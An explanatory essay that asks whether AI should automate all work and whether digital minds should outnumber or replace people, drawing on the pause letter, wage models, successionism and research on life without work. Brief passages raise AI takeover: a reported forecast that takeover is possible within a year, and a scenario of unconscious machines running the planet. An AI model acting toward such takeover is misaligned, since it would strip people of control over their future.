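# Should AI do every task, and should non-human minds be allowed to outnumber or replace people?

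## What exactly is being asked?

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to steer powerful technologies away from catastrophe. A week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. They gave their reasons as four questions. Two were "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" and "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?" The others were about propaganda and losing control of civilisation. The signatories added that such decisions should not be left to unelected technology leaders.

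They wanted a pause that covered all the main developers and that outsiders could verify. If the developers could not arrange one quickly, they wanted governments to impose it. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. Work on making existing systems safer could continue.

A week after publication, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. By 5 May there were 27,565, and the Future of Life Institute's website now shows 31,810. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed, as did the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who studies automation. The institute's selection of prominent signatories includes three research scientists from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory,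 but nobody who was then running DeepMind, OpenAI or their rival Anthropic.

The big laboratories did not pause. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work was still moving quickly six months later, though voters had begun telling pollsters about their fears and the White House had gathered voluntary safety commitments from technology companies. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios that the authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Other critics accused the signatories of making the language models of 2023 sound more capable than they were. That criticism may have been fair about GPT-4, but it has less force against a question about what AI might eventually do.

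On the letter's first anniversary, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, conceded in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He could point to government action: an American executive order on sharing safety tests, a declaration by 28 countries at a summit in Britain, and the European Union's AI Act. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter brought about. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before anyone signed the letter. The institute has since hardened its position, and in 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

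### Five choices inside two questions

The questions about jobs and non-human minds involve at least five separate choices: whether a machine should do a given task, whether people should stop needing paid work, whether AI should hold authority, whether digital minds should exist in large numbers, and whether those minds should take humanity's place. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the next.

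A task is one piece of work, such as reading a scan. A job is a bundle of tasks that one person does for pay. A radiologist's job also includes advising surgeons and telling frightened patients that a shadow is nothing to worry about. Software that reads the scan in the radiologist's place is automation. Software that marks suspicious patches for the radiologist to examine is augmentation, because the radiologist still does the task, but does it better. If the software working alone missed fewer tumours, a patient could want it to read every scan in the country and still oppose a world without paid work, because they think adults ought to earn their living.

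Such a world becomes possible under full automation, a state in which machines can do every economically valuable task at lower cost than people. Ability alone doesn't meet this definition, since a robot that lays perfect bricks at ten times a bricklayer's wage leaves the bricklayer employed. The definition also doesn't settle who gets the income, which depends on wages, ownership and taxes. Some people would be delighted to see paid work end but would still oppose putting AI in authority. Such a person might happily live on a share of the profits from automated firms and go fishing, but insist that elected human beings write every law.

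Authority means setting goals and having the last word on them, as opposed to carrying them out. A finance ministry that has an AI system draft its budget keeps its authority as long as ministers can reject the draft for reasons of their own. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people intend or value. Any serious case for AI in government needs both, since nobody wants an incompetent or hostile ruler, but a system with both could still be only an adviser. A person could also support AI authority while opposing digital minds. For example, they might trust such a system with the courts and the central bank because it takes no bribes, yet want it to have no inner life.

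In the strict sense, a digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience. In 2023 the institute used the phrase more loosely, for products that the laboratories were racing to build, and nobody knew then or knows now whether those systems experience anything. The strict sense matters because it bears on which systems are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count morally for their own sake. A dog is a moral patient but a car is not, since smashing a car wrongs its owner and not the car. A digital mind that could suffer would be a strong candidate, however unintelligent it was, while a superintelligence with no experience might have no interests to weigh. The letter's words "outsmart" and "outnumber" therefore raise different worries.

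People could also be outnumbered without being replaced. Someone might welcome a billion digital minds and want legal protection for them, but oppose replacing humans and expect them to keep having children and governing themselves. Iceland persists even though there are about twenty thousand other people in the world for every Icelander. The comparison assumes that digital minds would respect a border, which they might not.

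The five choices are logically separate, but in practice one could lead to another. If nobody in a country worked, its citizens might have little bargaining power left, and machines could gradually gain authority without a vote. This is a political prediction that needs its own evidence, because it doesn't follow from the definitions alone.

### What replacement could mean

Successionism is the view that AI should succeed humanity, either in steering the future or as the beings whose lives give the future value. Rudolf Laine, whom TIME lists as a co-author of the essay collection *The Intelligence Curse*, distinguished these two versions in a 2026 essay on the blog No Set Gauge. Laine credits the name "successionism" to Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who signed the 2023 letter.

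Control successionism, in Laine's terms, is the view that people should no longer set the course of the future by their own choices and judgement. In its mild form, societies adopt new institutions that only AI makes possible, which Laine finds entirely reasonable. In its strong form, people should make no choices about the world's future or even their own lives, because AI systems acting of their own volition would make those choices for them. Experiential successionism concerns whose experiences make the world matter. It holds that a universe with AIs and no humans or other organic life could have moral worth, and could be better than a human future. Someone can hold this view without thinking human lives are worthless.

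Either kind of succession can happen without the other. AI could rule ten billion contented people, so that control had passed to machines but experience was still human. Or humanity could die out peacefully and leave behind happy digital minds, bound by a constitution that people wrote and no machine can amend. Experience would then have passed to machines, but they would still live under human rules. In a third outcome, machines with no experience run the planet after the last human dies. Control has passed to AI, but if value depends on experience, nothing good or bad ever happens again. An experiential successionist has as much reason as anyone to fear that outcome, so it matters a great deal whether machines can feel anything.

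These questions predate chatbots. In 1863, Samuel Butler argued in the newspaper article "Darwin among the Machines" that people were creating their own successors. George Dyson, another signatory of the 2023 letter, reused the title for a book in 1997.

### What AI can do, and how soon it may do more

Forecasting world events is a decent test of general judgement, because the subjects vary widely and nobody can look up the answers. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, and that other AIs came second and fifth. In a separate summer tournament, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found a team of the ten best bots statistically level with ten professionals, trailing by 0.26 points a question, compared with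 about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. AI is also speeding up its own development. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated this autumn that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice the historical rate (anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it), and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Largely because of that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, in effect superintelligence, at 35–65% before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most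 aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of an acceleration as large as the one they now infer at under 4%, so the model was badly off, and their new forecast depends heavily on one report. Zvi Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

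These forecasts are about intellectual work. Full automation would also require capable, affordable robots. A system could meet every milestone without feeling anything.

### Where people start from

Humanists start from the worth of human beings and of people running their own lives. The Future of Life Institute, introducing the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, contrasts AI that amplifies human potential with AI that replaces people in ever more roles. Those who take the technological view start from the knowledge, wealth and relief of suffering that greater intelligence could bring. They see little reason to hold back a machine that does something better than people, and some extend this to governing or to inheriting the universe. The risk-focused start from survival and keeping mistakes reversible. They may share all the technologists' hopes and still refuse to build superintelligence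 until someone can show how to control it, because extinction can't be reversed.

These camps may disagree more about what will happen than about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and their premises from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists on three topics. On extinction and jobs, the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether anyone could recover from a failure.

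OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree partly about cause and effect, including whether the gains will concentrate in a few hands and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. They also disagree about whether the change is worth the instability. Definitions and values play a larger role in the dispute over human relationships. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not contest evidence from Eugenia Kuyda, founder of an AI companion company, that artificial companions reduce loneliness, but he doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is what people were looking for.

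One weakness of the method is that language models supplied premises the speakers never stated. The arguments for 76% of the conclusions had at least one such premise, and premises about values were the most likely to go unstated. Koçak and colleagues had two human coders check the results for thirty speakers, which helps. Podcast guests are also a narrow sample.

Evidence can do even less to settle the question of replacement. LeCun and Yampolskiy can argue about forecasts because they already agree that humanity should survive, but a successionist may not accept that. Better evidence about the speed of AI progress might one day settle the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy, but it would do very little to settle a dispute between either of them and someone who thinks the right machines would make better use of the planet.

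## What would full automation do to wages and incomes?

Most working-age adults live on their own wages or someone else's in their household, so a machine that does the work for less threatens their income first. Yet machines have been taking over work for more than two centuries, and wages in industrial countries have risen enormously in that time. The usual explanation is the task model, which *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) applied to American industry.

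In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, an economy produces things by completing tasks, and either people or machines do each one. Suppose a power loom takes over weaving. Weavers lose work, which economists call the displacement effect. But cloth gets cheaper, so customers buy more shirts and shirtmakers hire more people to sew them. The mill also needs someone to maintain the looms, a task that didn't exist before. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the creation of such tasks the reinstatement effect. In their model, new tasks that suit people better than machines always raise both the demand for labour and labour's share of income.

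New work may not appear as fast as automation eliminates existing work. Employment grew slowly in the three decades before 2019, which Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to faster displacement of workers by automation (especially in manufacturing), slower creation of new tasks for workers, and slower productivity growth.

New tasks also don't help workers if machines can do them from the first day. Korinek and Suh make this point about prompt engineering, or writing good instructions for AI systems, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). The job was new, but it consisted of old mental operations, such as deciding what you want, reading the output and judging whether to try again. A machine that could do all of these could do the new job too.

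### When no task is left over

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet takes almost none, while walking on two legs over rough ground takes a lot. As computing improves, machines can do tasks further up the ranking, and the rest still need a person. The tasks also depend on each other. For example, a hospital with unlimited scans isn't much use without nurses. Workers who do what machines can't are therefore valuable, as long as there aren't too many of them.

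Wages can rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks left to automate. But a human brain can only do so much computing, so there is plausibly a hardest task. If there is, automation will eventually reach it and wages will collapse, however much people save.

Wages can also collapse before machines can do every task. At Korinek and Suh's starting point, machines can do 61% of tasks and labour receives 66% of all income. If machines become able to do more tasks but nobody builds any more of them, their formula implies that output will be 31% higher and wages 64% lower by the time machines can do 82% of tasks. People still have the other 18% to themselves, but once machines can do more than 82%, there are too many people for the tasks that are left. The surplus workers have to take tasks that machines can also do, at the price of a machine, and competition lowers everyone else's pay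 to the same level.

Building more machines supports wages because it makes workers scarce again relative to machines. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, faster automation raises long-run wage growth until machines take over about 9% of the remaining human tasks each year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but more slowly as automation speeds up. Above 18%, they collapse and don't recover. The parameters were chosen for illustration, so these thresholds aren't forecasts, but they show that the same technology could raise or lower wages depending on how quickly it automates tasks.

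Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. When machines automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep pace, much as they have for a century. With full automation in 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete, while growth settles at 18% a year. With full automation in five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, machines take over a large block of tasks quickly, but some difficult ones take much longer. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up.

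Scarce land or minerals make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh assumed that 10% of income goes to such resources, wages peaked after about ten years even in the slow, business-as-usual scenario, and by year 25 labour had lost its scarcity value. Wages could keep growing even after machines can do everything if society reserves enough "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, for people.

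### What a person could charge

Economists often answer fears of mass unemployment with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than the receptionist still hires the receptionist, because typing would take time away from surgery. An AI system's computing time is limited too, so people should always find something worth doing, but the principle doesn't determine how much that work would pay.

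Suppose an AI writes ten reports in an hour, and the hour of computing costs $1. Each report then costs 10 cents, and no customer will pay a person more than that for an equally good one. Someone who writes one report an hour can therefore earn at most 10 cents an hour. If computing were so scarce that the same hour cost $300, each report would cost $30, and the same person, working at the same speed, could earn up to $30 an hour.

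A person can earn more by switching to work where the AI's advantage is smaller. Suppose that in an hour the AI can write ten reports or conduct two telephone interviews, while the person can do one of either. If computing costs $1 an hour, switching from reports to interviews raises the most the person can earn in an hour from 10 cents to 50 cents. If computing costs $300 an hour, the maximum rises from $30 to $150. Trade is still worthwhile in both cases, but only expensive computing leaves the person with anything like a living wage at today's prices. Cheap computing would also make many goods cheaper, so 50 cents might buy plenty of software, but it might not buy much food if data centre operators were bidding against farmers for land and electricity.

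*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) turns this into a general result. Pascual Restrepo, who also worked on the task model with Acemoglu, has been on an economic advisory council at Anthropic since May 2025. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing without limit. He divides work into bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, and supplementary work, which it can grow without. Producing energy would be bottleneck work, while hospitality and crafts might be supplementary.

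Restrepo explains why AI would work on every bottleneck, meaning the essential work that growth depends on, rather than leave some to people alone. If people alone did half of this work, the AI half could expand every year but the human half couldn't, and growth would stall. People could still work alongside AI or keep some supplementary work to themselves, but their pay couldn't exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them, because above that price someone would buy the computing instead.

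Total income keeps growing with the supply of computing but wages do not, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo estimates that a brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers perform about 10^21, with a long-run ceiling that might be as high as 10^54. By these estimates, today's computers match at most 100,000 brains, so computing would be very scarce at first and early wages would be nearer the $300 case than the $1 case. This is only mildly reassuring, because software may need far less computing than a brain to write the same report.

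Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and carry on as before. If they earned less in the outside economy than they could in the zone, moving them there would raise output, so a competitive market would already have moved them. This argument covers the sum of wages and not each person's, and it assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other inputs. Real workers need land, fuel and machinery, and the people in the zone would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo replies that AI would expand the supply of energy and even usable land, and that the combined income from wages and all these resources would still rise. But that extra income would go to whoever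 owns the land.

The difficulty of automating physical work is another reason for doubt. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, is that some of the thinking people find hardest is easy to automate, while some of the movements they find easiest are hard to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds separate costs for cognitive and physical work to Restrepo's equations. In this model, if physical work remains expensive to automate, people keep a share of income even with unlimited computing, though automation in that case is not full.

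### Would firms automate that far?

Firms may not want to automate everything they can. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) studied 420 visual tasks in 263 American occupations. They surveyed 3,778 people familiar with the jobs about how often workers make mistakes. To find the cost of matching workers' accuracy, they trained an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of data, model size and difficulty. They then estimated how much working time each level of accuracy would save and compared that saving with the cost.

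On a task with two possible answers, such as whether a part is defective, a small system could replace 80% of the labour. Raising that to 91% took four times the data, five times the training and a model 20 times the size. It can therefore be cheaper to automate the easy cases and keep a person for the rest.

Li and colleagues estimate that if every firm has to build its own system, it is worth automating only 10.8% of the labour in these tasks, measured by pay. Only 2.4% is in tasks worth automating fully, and over 99.99% of firms would automate nothing. If one system serves the whole economy, the share worth automating rises to 99.6%, with 95.8% in tasks that machines take over completely. Sharing within a single narrow industry is enough to reach 96.7%.

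Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. That is hard to believe given their own numbers. AI companies sell the same model to millions of customers, which looks much more like sharing a model than like every firm building its own. A shared model may still need costly adjustment to a particular firm's work, though, and Li and colleagues treat the economy-wide case as an upper limit. They also expect less automation where tasks are harder. Vision systems would take over about 24% of an airport security screener's working time but only about 6% of a zoologist's, since a zoologist may have to tell hundreds of species apart. The vision tasks in the study together account for less than 4% of American pay, and the survey dates from late 2023, so the study is better evidence about how the costs vary than about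 what AI can do in December 2026.

Automation might also stall for lack of investment. Workers' savings fund some of the investment in robots and data centres, and workers who lose their wages save less. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "breakaway" as the point at which owners of machines and AI save enough from their own income to maintain the system and keep extending it. An economy can reach this point while people still do many of its tasks. Automation can help to finance itself even while reducing output, because it shifts income from workers to AI owners, whose savings pay for more automation. A fall in workers' savings therefore would not reliably slow or stop automation. The paper is purely theoretical and gives no estimate of how close any real economy is to breakaway.

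Edhan and Hellman also show why jobs could last for a long time and then disappear quickly. A job needs a person as long as one of its core tasks does. If machines can do 90% of tasks, and the remaining 10% are scattered at random, a job with ten core tasks has a 65% chance of still needing someone. When machines can do 99%, the chance drops below 10%. Average pay per surviving job can hold steady or rise throughout, even as the total paid to labour shrinks towards zero.

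At the end of 2026, the American labour market is far from that outcome. Unemployment is about 4%, which is low by historical standards. This is weak evidence about what comes next, because in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario wages also rise a little before they collapse. Unemployment may also be the wrong thing to watch, because in these models everyone who wants a job can find one, but wages fall.

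### Living without wages

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) agree in *Life after work* that full automation would make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to stay alive. They still want full automation as soon as possible because they expect incomes to soar. They point out that people also get income from investments, rent and government payments.

All three have a product to sell, since they work at Mechanize, a company that Tamay Besiroglu launched in April 2025 to automate the whole economy, starting with white-collar work. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that Mechanize measured its potential market by the world's wages, about $60 trillion a year, of which American workers earn $18 trillion. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor" because he had previously co-founded Epoch AI, a non-profit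 that studies where AI is heading. At the time, Besiroglu said that wages would rise because people would be worth more in roles that AI couldn't fill. By October, he and his colleagues were predicting that wages would collapse. The two statements are compatible if the first describes partial automation and the second describes full automation, but a worker who heard only the first would have misunderstood the company's goal.

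Barnett and colleagues use child labour as a historical precedent. Farming families once put children to work from age five because they couldn't afford not to. Then reapers, combine harvesters and power looms raised output, parents stopped needing their children's earnings, and governments built schools and outlawed child labour. They think future laws may treat adult work as superfluous or even inhumane. But children could stop working because their parents' labour had become more valuable. Under full automation, nobody in the household has valuable labour, so someone else has to support them. Retirement is a better precedent, since millions of people already live on pensions and savings, though today's workers pay for most of those pensions.

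Barnett and colleagues also compare the future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive most of the welfare benefits. Citizens can retire at 50, and their minimum pension is more than $5,700 a month. Barnett and colleagues suggest that with trillions of digital workers in place of the migrants, everyone could live like a Qatari citizen. Qatar shows that a small group can live very well on the work of others, but the benefits go to citizens of a state that owns an enormous gas field.

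Barnett and colleagues call a tenfold rise in output a very conservative estimate. They say that if American tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. The United States has about 270 million adults, so the payments would cost about $40 trillion a year. That is more than the country's current output of a little over $30 trillion, but only about 13% of an economy ten times the size. Federal taxes now take about 17% of output, and the same share of the larger economy would cover the payments and leave more than the federal government's entire current spending.

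The arithmetic holds, but it depends heavily on the tax assumption. Payroll taxes supply about a third of federal revenue, and income tax, much of it on wages, supplies about half. If wages collapsed, most of that revenue would be lost. Revenue would rise tenfold only if Congress shifted taxes onto profits, land or computing. Even at the 18% growth in Korinek and Suh's simulations, output takes about 14 years to rise tenfold, and wages may collapse long before that. At today's output, a 13% share would give each adult about $15,000 a year.

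Ownership could fill some of the gap. Barnett and colleagues note that most families in rich countries own something, such as a house or a retirement fund, and that even a small stake would be worth a lot in a much richer world. If the economy grew tenfold and share prices rose with it, a family with $50,000 in shares would have $500,000, and could draw perhaps $20,000 a year from it. Families without assets would get no such income, and the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. Restrepo suggests spreading the gains through a universal income, or by treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns.

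History supports Barnett and colleagues' view that governments would make the $150,000 payments. Social spending in developed countries has grown from less than 10% of output in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35% today, and the payments would need a smaller share than these countries already spend. Barnett and colleagues argue that the rich would have abolished progressive taxes long ago if they controlled politics, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that billionaires always get their way. But welfare states grew up in economies that ran on their citizens' labour, which gave those citizens bargaining power. Without that power, the trend may not survive the full automation that Barnett and colleagues want.

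The case is much weaker for countries that own little AI. Barnett and colleagues limit their optimism about the poor to citizens of high-income democracies. They rely on a trend of redistribution within countries, but there is very little redistribution across borders. Rich countries give well under 1% of their national income in foreign aid. Many of the migrants in the Qatar comparison come from Nepal, where money sent home by workers abroad equals about a quarter of the country's output. Nepal receives its share of Gulf wealth as wages, which full automation would cut off. A government can't tax data centres in another country, although it can own shares in them. Norway's state investment fund already holds about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so Norwegians could profit from AI companies they had no part in building, but Nepal has no comparable fund.

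## Would people live well if nobody had to work?

Many people wouldn't want a life without work, even if governments ensured that everyone could live comfortably without a job. Bharat Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* (2025) describes a survey in which Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work, and 67% said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Younger people and non-voters were keener than others on being free to follow their own interests, but even among them fewer than 30% saw it as a good thing. Respondents as a whole also preferred a government job guarantee to a universal basic income.

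Most of them were guessing about a life they had never lived. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) instead draws on research about people who already live without a job, or who could afford to. All four authors work at Google DeepMind, which is building AI, though their findings don't make the technology look especially good.

### People who don't work, or don't have to

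Losing a job is very bad for people. Some of the best evidence comes from factory closures, because healthy workers lose their jobs along with sick ones, so illness can't explain who ends up unemployed. The economists Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen found that workers in Denmark who lost their jobs this way were 79% more likely to die in the year it happened, and still 11% more likely twenty years later. This is a large increase in a small risk, because few people of working age die in any given year. But it happened despite Denmark's generous welfare state, which should have reduced the harm.

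Some research finds that unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but feel about as cheerful from day to day because they spend more of the day on leisure.

A secure income would probably remove much of the harm of unemployment, but not all of it. The psychologist Marie Jahoda argued in 1981 that a job also provides a timetable, company, status, regular activity and a purpose shared with others, and that losing these causes most of the harm. David Fryer replied that the main problem was lack of money. When Peter Creed and S. R. Macintyre tested both theories on unemployed Australians, financial strain was the best predictor of how people felt, but status, a timetable and shared purpose also mattered. They surveyed people only once, so they couldn't tell whether money trouble caused the distress or the other way round.

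Retirees already live without jobs, and in large American surveys that follow the same people for years, more than 90% of them say they are satisfied. Mo Wang, who followed people as they retired, found that about 70% felt much the same afterwards, 25% dipped and then recovered, and 5% improved, often because they had left a job they disliked. Nobody showed a lasting decline, although Wang's sample included only people who lived for at least eight years or so after retiring. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis, however, used differences between countries' pension rules to show that retiring early reduces cognitive ability.

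Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed Germans who went straight from unemployment to retirement and found that their life satisfaction rose significantly, even though their income and daily routine barely changed. They still had no job, but nobody expected them to have one any more. In a wider European study, depression fell by 23% when people passed their country's early retirement age.

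Unlike the unemployed, lottery winners have money and can choose whether to keep working. They are useful to study because chance, rather than health or ambition, decides which players get rich. In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues cite, 85–89% of winners went on working. The average Swedish prize was just under $400,000 in 2026 money, which is too little for most people to retire on at forty. The American evidence is stronger because the prizes were larger, averaging $7.2 million in one study. Winners in that study who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, which implies that the minority who quit had won an average of around $20 million, so the size of the prize did make a difference. Many of the Swedish winners used the money to cut their hours or take a few weeks of unpaid leave.

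The Gulf states have used their wealth to give citizens jobs. In 2001, most of these states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Surveys across Arab countries find that public employees are happier than private-sector employees, but public jobs also offered higher pay, more security and lighter duties, so the surveys can't show that a government job in itself makes people happy. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which put unemployed young Americans to work on conservation projects during the Great Depression, provides better evidence. Anna Aizer and colleagues found that taking part added about a year to a man's life and 4.6% to his lifetime earnings, and a randomised trial of a modern successor gave similar results.

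Spouses who live on a partner's income come closest to having someone else provide for them indefinitely. In a survey of mothers, Lucia Ciciolla and colleagues found that having a job mattered less to how mothers were doing than whether they wanted one. Those at home who wanted to work were doing worst, worse even than those who worked only because they needed the money. The arrangement can also end. I-Fen Lin and Susan Brown followed older Americans through divorce and found that women's standard of living fell by 45% and men's by 21%. An income is secure only if the recipient can count on whoever pays it, which is also a political problem when the payer is a government.

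### Why the groups differ

Chan and colleagues attribute these results to whether people chose to stop working, whether they can get what a job provides elsewhere, and what the people around them expect.

The evidence is fairly consistent that people fare worse when they don't choose to retire. Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they had to stop working because of illness, a layoff or a relative who needed care, and their wellbeing declines much as it does for unemployed people. The gap between them and people who chose to retire remains when researchers account for health and income, although ill health could explain some of it.

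Volunteering improves older people's life satisfaction and sense of purpose, and hobbies help too. Some studies find benefits from volunteering just one hour a week, with little further gain beyond two. If two hours of volunteering can provide much of the benefit of a job, people don't need most of the working week to get that benefit.

Expectations explain why the Germans felt better once they could call themselves retired. They also explain why a British study found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner or many others in the region are out of work too. Men generally suffer more than women from losing a job, presumably because others expect them to earn. This is encouraging for a world in which nobody has a job, since people would have no workers to feel ashamed in front of. Attitudes to work have changed before. Asterisk's *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other* points out that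 before industrialisation people had very little sense that working was dignified or meaningful in itself.

None of the five groups has lived in a world where nobody had to work. Unemployed people are looking for work while their neighbours have it. Retirees can feel that they have earned their rest, which a 20-year-old who has never had a job cannot. Lottery winners still have employers who want them to work. Gulf citizens live among millions of foreign workers, and stay-at-home parents do work that their families would otherwise have to pay for. All of them live in societies that depend on human labour, and most have somebody who relies on them. The research is therefore a better guide to the next decade or two, when some people may lose their jobs while others keep theirs, than to full automation.

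### Is work bad for us anyway?

Some philosophers, such as John Danaher, would be glad to see jobs go. In *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019), he defines work as anything people do for an economic reward, and welcomes its automation. He objects to the system in which people work because it gives employers too much power over their staff, is increasingly insecure and unequal, and takes over people's free time and even their thoughts. He doesn't claim that people who love their jobs are fooling themselves. He compares the system to a collective action problem, in which each person does what is sensible and everyone ends up worse off. For instance, an employee who answers emails at ten at night may get ahead, but once the whole office does it, nobody gets ahead and everyone loses their evenings.

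These arguments could equally support better labour laws. Danaher sees this, so he also argues that life without work would be better than work, because people could pursue whatever they think is worth doing. His case depends on this claim, and he raises the main difficulty with it himself. Machines good enough to end paid work would take over not only the jobs people hate but also scientific discovery and helping the poor, which many people would want to do with their freedom.

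People could try to keep up with machines by merging with them. Danaher once favoured this but turned against it in his book *Automation and Utopia*, partly because it would still mean a life of work, according to the Dublin Review of Books. He now prefers a life of games, including those in virtual worlds. He uses the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers, for example, use clubs when they could carry the ball to the hole. Danaher adds that winning must serve no higher purpose, though the skill, the friendships and the disappointment are all real. He thinks this life would suit craftspeople, who work for the love of doing something well, and that craft would be better off without customers and deadlines.

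Without work, people might become idle or withdrawn. Danaher replies that jobs keep people away from family and friends, and that people in basic income experiments have not become idle. The experiments support him less than they seem to, because most are temporary and participants still live among neighbours with jobs. He also defends idleness as a free way to live, so his case depends less on how people would behave.

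### Winning a game and finding a cure

Danaher and his fellow philosopher Sven Nyholm use the term "achievement gap" for the loss of accomplishments that people can claim as their own. They say the size of an achievement depends on how valuable the result is, how far the person brought it about by more than luck, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and whether the person chose to do it. Automation can reduce the first three even for people who keep their jobs. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by software may be exhausted by evening, but had no part in planning the route.

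A grandmaster would now lose to a phone app, according to Prospect's *Have computers ruined chess*, but people still play chess. The result of a game never mattered much to the world, so stronger machines don't make it matter less. As long as nobody cheats, the winner still made every move and spent years learning to play that well. That wasn't enough for Lee Sedol, who won 18 world titles at the board game Go. He lost 4–1 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that he could no longer be at the top even if he became number one. He had wanted to be the best player, human or machine, which most people who play games never aim to be.

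Medical research is different because its point is the cure. Suppose a team would need thirty years to cure a cancer and an AI system could do it in a week. If hospitals waited so that the team could have the satisfaction, patients would die in the meantime. Danaher makes the same argument about self-driving cars: if they turn out to be safer, nobody has the right to insist on driving and put others in danger. So the researchers should step aside. They could still work on the problem without looking at the answer, but that would be a game, and it isn't why they went into medicine. Danaher replies that every way of life gives up some goods for others. This is true, and most researchers would surely accept the trade if they thought about the patients. But they would still lose the chance to do work that other people need, which chess can't replace, and so would a plumber who no longer gets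 to fix an old woman's boiler in January.

### When no effort is necessary

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that superintelligence is safe, people use it well, and they reach a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom thinks losing jobs is the shallow part of the problem. Societies could deal with it by developing a culture of leisure that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. The deep part is that even self-improvement would become pointless. Nobody would need to go jogging if tiny robots could exercise their muscles overnight, or take French lessons if a machine could write French into their brain.

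Bostrom offers different answers to people with different standards, which Scott Alexander sets out from least to most strict in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Anyone who only wants to feel good can have endless bliss. Someone who thinks that is cheating can appreciate great art, or a nice cup of tea, which is as good the hundred-thousandth time. People who need a challenge can climb Everest on foot, as they do now even though they could hire a helicopter. If a climber insists on making a difference to somebody, another person could arrange to be sad unless the climber reaches the summit. Alexander finds this last idea gimmicky, and he isn't sure that even sport would survive. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict what every weightlifter would lift, so the result would be known before the contest began. He prefers Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones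 where the technology is absent and a climber who falls really dies.

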